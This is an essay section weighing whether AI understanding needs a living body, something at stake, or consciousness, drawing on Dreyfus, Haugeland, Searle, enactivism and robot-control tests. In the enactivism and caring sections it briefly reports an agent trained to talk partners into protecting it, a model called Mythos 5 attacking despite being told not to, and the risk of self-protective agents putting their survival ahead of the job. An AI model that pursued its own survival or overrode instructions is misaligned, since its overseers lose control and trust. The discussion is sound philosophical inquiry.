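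Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the work on Othello with seven language models, including Mistral, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. All of them learned the layout of the board, with up to 99 per cent accuracy, and represented it in similar ways, so the finding doesn't depend on one small design. But the researchers trained these models on Othello games, so the result doesn't show that a model trained on ordinary text keeps an equally accurate record of who is in which room in a novel.

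Researchers have found that ordinary language models also add using repeating patterns, such as whether a sum is odd or even and what its last digit is. Anthropic researchers found that Claude 3.5 Haiku detects when a line of text is nearly full by rotating a representation of how many characters are on it. So the geometry of the small network has counterparts in large ones, which work alongside rougher methods. It is less certain that large models go through the same clear shift from memorising to using a rule, because they learn thousands of tasks at once and may be at a different stage with each.

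Most of these mechanisms explain how a model does a single sum, recalls a single fact or places a single line break, and researchers may be finding the tidiest ones first. None of them explains how Claude came to suggest √X theta lifts for the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

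## Whether understanding needs a living body, something at stake, or consciousness

Some philosophers think a language model is the wrong kind of thing to understand anything, whatever researchers discover inside it. They object that it isn't alive, has nothing to lose, and hasn't been shown to feel anything. Each objection could be a prediction that AI will fail at some kinds of work, or only a claim that it has no mind. A machine without a mind might still do the work, so only a prediction of failure is a reason to doubt that AI can reach human level.

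### Skill and the body

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus began criticising AI in the 1960s, when its leading programs applied rules to stored facts. He thought human intelligence rests on bodily skill instead. A teacher in a familiar classroom ignores the chalk dust in the corners, but when the room gets too warm, she feels an urge to open a window. She doesn't have to work out which facts about the room matter, because years of experience have changed how rooms look to her.

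Dreyfus (2007) offers this in *Why Heideggerian AI Failed* as a way to avoid the frame problem, the difficulty of finding what is relevant without checking everything. Minsky had suggested giving programs descriptions of typical situations, such as a birthday party, each listing the facts that usually matter there. But a program would need a further description to recognise that it was at a birthday party, and another to know when to use that one.

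Dreyfus found a better model in the neuroscientist Walter Freeman's work on rabbits. When a hungry rabbit finds a carrot by smell, its success strengthens connections in the part of its brain that handles smell. The next time it smells a carrot, that whole region settles into a pattern that reflects what carrots have meant to the rabbit. The rabbit is then ready to eat, without having to look up the fact that carrots are edible. Learning one new smell also shifts the patterns for all the others.

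On this account, an animal learns what is significant because it has needs. For example, finding a carrot is a success only for a rabbit that wants to eat. Dreyfus concluded that a machine could learn to act intelligently in our world only if it had a detailed model of a body like ours, with our desires, pleasures and pains. He thought such machines "haven't a chance of being realized in the real world".

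That is a claim about ability, and language models have done much better than it suggests. The philosopher John Haugeland gave an example in a 2006 interview with Pagondiotis, *Intelligence and the ability to take responsibility*. "The box was in the pen" normally refers to a playpen, but after "They never found the microfilm" the box might be tiny and the pen a fountain pen. Old rule-based programs handled such shifts very badly. According to Lemelin (2025), in *Haugeland’s understanding*, the researchers behind the leading test of this kind of common sense, including Davis and Marcus, now accept that language models have beaten it.

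The likely reason is that people with bodies have written an enormous amount about what matters to them, so a network that has never been hot can learn from their writing that people in hot rooms open windows. This is also the best objection to Dreyfus. His argument was strongest against programs whose designers had to list the relevant facts by hand.

### Language models in control of robots

Physical skill is a harder test, because people rarely write down how they knit or ride a bicycle. In *Can bolting LLMs onto robots improve the robots' performance?*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks says that language has nothing to do with the hard problems of robotics.

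Artificial Analysis, in *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), had language models control a simulated robot with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. Each model practised a task five times and kept only the notes and code it wrote. It then tried the task in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and details. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes. It played every melody on a toy piano, did every sum on an abacus, and fitted every part onto a cart that arrived on a conveyor. But no model ended an episode with any laundry in the washing machine, and in 90 attempts the models left a total of only five dishes in the dishwasher rack.

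Dreyfus had noticed this pattern decades earlier. In *The Role of the Body in Intelligent Behavior*, he wrote that computers did best at abilities people had thought uniquely human, such as logic, and struggled with those we share with animals. A robot that can add but can't load a washing machine fits his description.

The gap is closing quickly, though. 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) reports tests by the company XDOF on real two-armed robots, with 30 attempts at each of 16 tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 41.2 per cent of the time, up from 19.6 per cent for GPT-6 Astra two months before. It tied a knot and unfolded a T-shirt, which no model had managed in 143 earlier attempts. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) ranks language models first and second in its index of robot control, ahead of purpose-built systems. These results are hard to reconcile with Brooks's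 view, although most tasks on real robots remain unsolved.

Some of the failures look like missing know-how. According to 新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*, a model in another simulated test recognised a cooking pot but gripped it awkwardly, where a cook would reach for the handles without thinking. When the testers told the model to hold the handles, it lifted the pot with both hands, so a one-sentence instruction was enough to supply the know-how it lacked.

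Robots have learned other skills, such as inserting a key and spreading peanut butter, from people who demonstrated them by remote control. The robots used only cameras, although the designer of these challenges for humanoid robots told Scientific American, in *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, that he had expected both tasks to require a sense of force. An AI needs some kind of body to do physical work, but these results don't suggest that the body has to be alive.

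### Controlling a body and having one

Dreyfus meant much more by having a body than being able to move one. *Robot-Use Agents* compares a language model's control of a robot to puppeteering, and predicts that AI agents will use robots as they already use digital tools. In the Artificial Analysis test, a model that dropped a dish lost points, but it felt no pain and its survival was not at risk. Murray Shanahan makes a related point about language in *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022), where he discusses SayCan, a robot that uses a language model to follow instructions. People learn language by talking to one another while they do things together in a shared world, but SayCan's model learned from text, and connecting it to a robot afterwards doesn't change how it learned.

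Enactive theories have a stronger requirement for understanding. Francisco Varela, Evan Thompson and Eleanor Rosch argued in 1991 that organisms bring forth meaning through what they do, rather than simply representing a world that already has it. Later enactivists tied this meaning to an organism's need to stay alive. On this view, sugar is food only for an organism that needs it, such as a bacterium. By the same reasoning, a charging point means nothing to a robot, though it may be important to the robot's owner.

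*Measuring the Machine* (2026) draws a milder conclusion from enactivism. It holds that a language model can take part in making meaning with a person, even though the model has no intentionality of its own (its states aren't about anything by themselves).

In *Synthetic Linguistic Agency*, Chen and Chen (2026) turn the enactive view of language into three conditions. An agent must have a continuing body that bears the consequences of its actions, take part in exchanges that change both sides, and be in a precarious position, so that its future depends partly on what it does. They find that an ordinary chatbot meets none of these conditions and that SayCan meets only the first. But they count simulated bodies, and identify six existing systems that meet all three conditions. In one, language-model agents negotiate over power supplies and shut down permanently if theirs run out.

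Chen and Chen also built an agent that learns which ways of speaking make a partner more willing to protect it. When damage to the agent carried over from one encounter to the next, how it spoke affected its chances of survival. When they reset its body for each encounter, how it spoke still influenced the partner but no longer affected the agent's future.

Many enactivists would object that a number labelled "health" isn't a life. If they are right, meeting the requirement for a living body depends on what kind of thing the system is. If Chen and Chen are right, engineers can already meet it in simple simulations. Neither view implies that agents with something to lose would be better at law or plumbing. An enactivist could predict that only such agents will keep adapting when their instructions don't cover a situation, but the models that worked out the unfamiliar ARC games did so without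 their survival depending on it. An agent that had to protect itself might also sometimes put its own safety ahead of the job.

### Why Haugeland thought computers don't care

Haugeland wrote in 1979 that "the trouble with artificial intelligence is that computers don't give a damn". Lancaster University's *The Prospects for AI* retells one of his examples. A dog frightens a woman's pet rat, which runs up her trouser leg. Afraid of crushing it, she "very sheepishly" lets down her jeans in front of passers-by and pulls it out. Someone translating the story into German has to choose between words for "sheepish" that suggest being simple, stupid or bashful. Haugeland thought only a translator who appreciated the woman's embarrassment could choose correctly, and that this requires a sense of self that can suffer embarrassment.

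This is a claim about ability, but the conclusion doesn't follow. A translator who has never felt embarrassed could still learn that "bashful" fits by reading thousands of descriptions of people accidentally undressing in public. *Does Artificial Intelligence Require Artificial Ego?* similarly objects that Haugeland hasn't shown that understanding such feelings requires simulating them, and that even if it does, a system could simulate them without having them.

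Lemelin defends Haugeland in a different way. He accepts that language models now handle ambiguity, common sense and the twists of a story, which Haugeland had used as tests. But he argues that caring changes the nature of human understanding and is not an extra ingredient added to these abilities, so a machine that gives the same answers has a different capacity. This is his reply to the many people who think that humans and machines could both understand, though by different means, just as birds and aeroplanes both fly.

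For him, caring means taking responsibility for one's whole way of making sense of things and being ready to give it up if it fails. He adds that recent progress shows no sign of limits in principle on what language models can output. His version of the argument is therefore about what understanding is, and does not imply that language models will make mistakes in translation.

Haugeland told Pagondiotis that nobody could be a scientist without caring whether theory and observation agree, and that scientists must sometimes be willing to abandon a whole theory. A researcher who ignored contradictions would do bad work. But Lean rejects every invalid step in a proof without caring about mathematics, so software can supply some of the discipline that people get from caring. Abandoning a theory is harder to automate, and the Riemann proof doesn't show whether AI can do it, because Alpöge and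 Claude were working within accepted mathematics.

### Reckoning and judgment

The philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith expressed a similar worry by contrasting reckoning with judgment. Mitchell explains in *On Brian Cantwell Smith and the Promise of AI* that reckoning is calculation, at which AI already excels, while judgment is "dispassionate deliberative thought, grounded in ethical commitment and responsible action". Smith held that a system can't take something to be an object unless being right or wrong about it matters to the system.

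Suppose a typing error has changed a patient's dose from 5 milligrams to 50. Software that only calculates might work out a perfect schedule for giving 50, whereas a good doctor would stop because she is thinking about the patient. The doctor performs better, but software may not need her concern for the patient to do the same. A program can compare the dose with a safe range, and the J-space experiments suggest that a language model can notice a dangerous dose too.

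Smith was terrified that people would rely on reckoning where they needed judgment. Mythos 5's behaviour gives this fear some support, since its answers to questions about harm didn't guide its actions. Something that serves the function of caring is therefore important for doing a job well, at least when the job could hurt someone.

People also do things they know are harmful. Smith called judgment a standard that human thinking should aspire to, which allows that people often fall short. Whether a hospital should trust a doctor or a machine with a particular decision depends on how often and how badly each gets it wrong.

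Mitchell also quotes the philosopher Margaret Boden, who said that robots won't take over "because they couldn't care less". This is too comforting, because a system trained to complete tasks could do great damage in the process without wanting power or caring who gets hurt.

### Whether trained goals could count as caring

In a practical sense, a system cares about a result if it tracks whether the result has happened, works towards it in many situations, and gives up other things for it. AlphaGo does some of this, but only within a game of Go. Language models state consistent preferences, but in the writing competitions those preferences had no reliable effect on how well the models wrote. This is evidence that those models lack one kind of caring, but it doesn't show that training could never produce it.

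Where a goal came from doesn't settle whose it is. Evolution gave people their fear of falling and much of their love for their children, and nobody thinks those feelings belong to evolution. The same reasoning answers the objection that a trained goal belongs to the developers who chose it.

Haugeland also objected that people can refuse to follow a rule, but a computer can't refuse to run its highest-priority program. A language model does have to carry out its arithmetic, just as a person's neurons have to follow the laws of physics. But the arithmetic doesn't include a rule that the model must do whatever it is told. Mythos 5, for example, sometimes attacked even after being explicitly told not to.

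A machine can disobey without being responsible, and Haugeland would want one that could stand by its values and revise them for good reasons. If that only requires behaving in certain ways over a long period, developers could in principle train and test a machine for it. If the machine must also feel the weight of its decisions, then requiring it to care means requiring it to be conscious.

### Consciousness and meaning

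Searle thought that brains produce minds through their biological powers, much as stomachs digest food. A computer simulation of a storm doesn't make anyone wet, and he saw no reason to expect a simulation of a mind to understand anything.

But some processes produce the same thing when a computer simulates them. A simulated calculation gives a real sum. Larry Hauser uses this kind of case in *Why Isn't My Pocket Calculator a Thinking Thing?*. Most people agree that his calculator adds and subtracts, but not that it thinks. Translations and diagnoses are like sums, because a correct one is useful whatever produced it. Searle may be right that the machine lacks a mind, but that wouldn't make its translations worse.

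The philosophers Terence Horgan and George Graham connect consciousness more directly to meaning. Whenever you see a rabbit, you also see a collection of attached rabbit parts, so it is hard to say what in your behaviour or your brain's wiring makes your thought a thought about the rabbit rather than its parts. Yet you seem to know which you are thinking about. Horgan and Graham argue that the experience of having the thought determines which one it is about. On this view, a machine without experience would have no thoughts about rabbits, however well it talked about them.

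Experience doesn't fully determine what someone means, though. Putnam and his imaginary double presumably had the same experience when they thought of an "elm", yet Putnam meant elms and his double meant beeches.

People can also process meanings without being aware of them. In 1998 Dehaene, Naccache and several colleagues asked volunteers to press a button to show whether a number was larger or smaller than 5. Just before each number, they flashed another one too briefly for the volunteers to see consciously. The volunteers responded slightly faster when both numbers were on the same side of 5, even if one was a digit and the other a written word. They must have processed what the hidden number meant, not just its shape.

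A defender of Horgan and Graham could reply that these volunteers were conscious beings who would have seen the number if it had stayed on the screen longer. Searle held that an unconscious state counts as a thought only if it could in principle become conscious. The experiment shows that meaning can affect how people do a task without being experienced at that moment, but it doesn't refute Searle's view, because it can't show what a number would mean to something that had never experienced anything.

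### Using information and feeling it

Masley (2026), in *Why I believe current AI models can really think and understand*, relies on Ned Block's distinction between access consciousness and phenomenal consciousness. Access consciousness means that information is available to many parts of a mind at once. Phenomenal consciousness means that there is something it is like to be in a state, as there is with a toothache. Masley argues that most human thinking and understanding doesn't depend on consciousness, and that current AI can reproduce the kind of access that the rest depends on.

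In *Doing and Feeling*, Harnad rejects the distinction. He thinks a conscious state is simply a felt one, so an unfelt state is no more conscious than the workings of a burglar alarm. If he is right, "access consciousness" is a bad name, but a system can still make information widely available, and what it can do depends on that availability.

The hidden-number effect was small and brief, and people seem to need conscious access for harder work, such as following an argument with several steps. Claude's J-space seems to have a similar role in two-step reasoning. This supports the idea that demanding work needs shared information, but it doesn't show whether Claude feels anything.

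Perhaps no system could share information so flexibly without also having experiences. A sufficiently capable AI would then be conscious, which would matter a great deal for how people ought to treat it but would not limit its abilities. Consciousness would be a barrier to human-level AI only if some work required it and machines could not have it.
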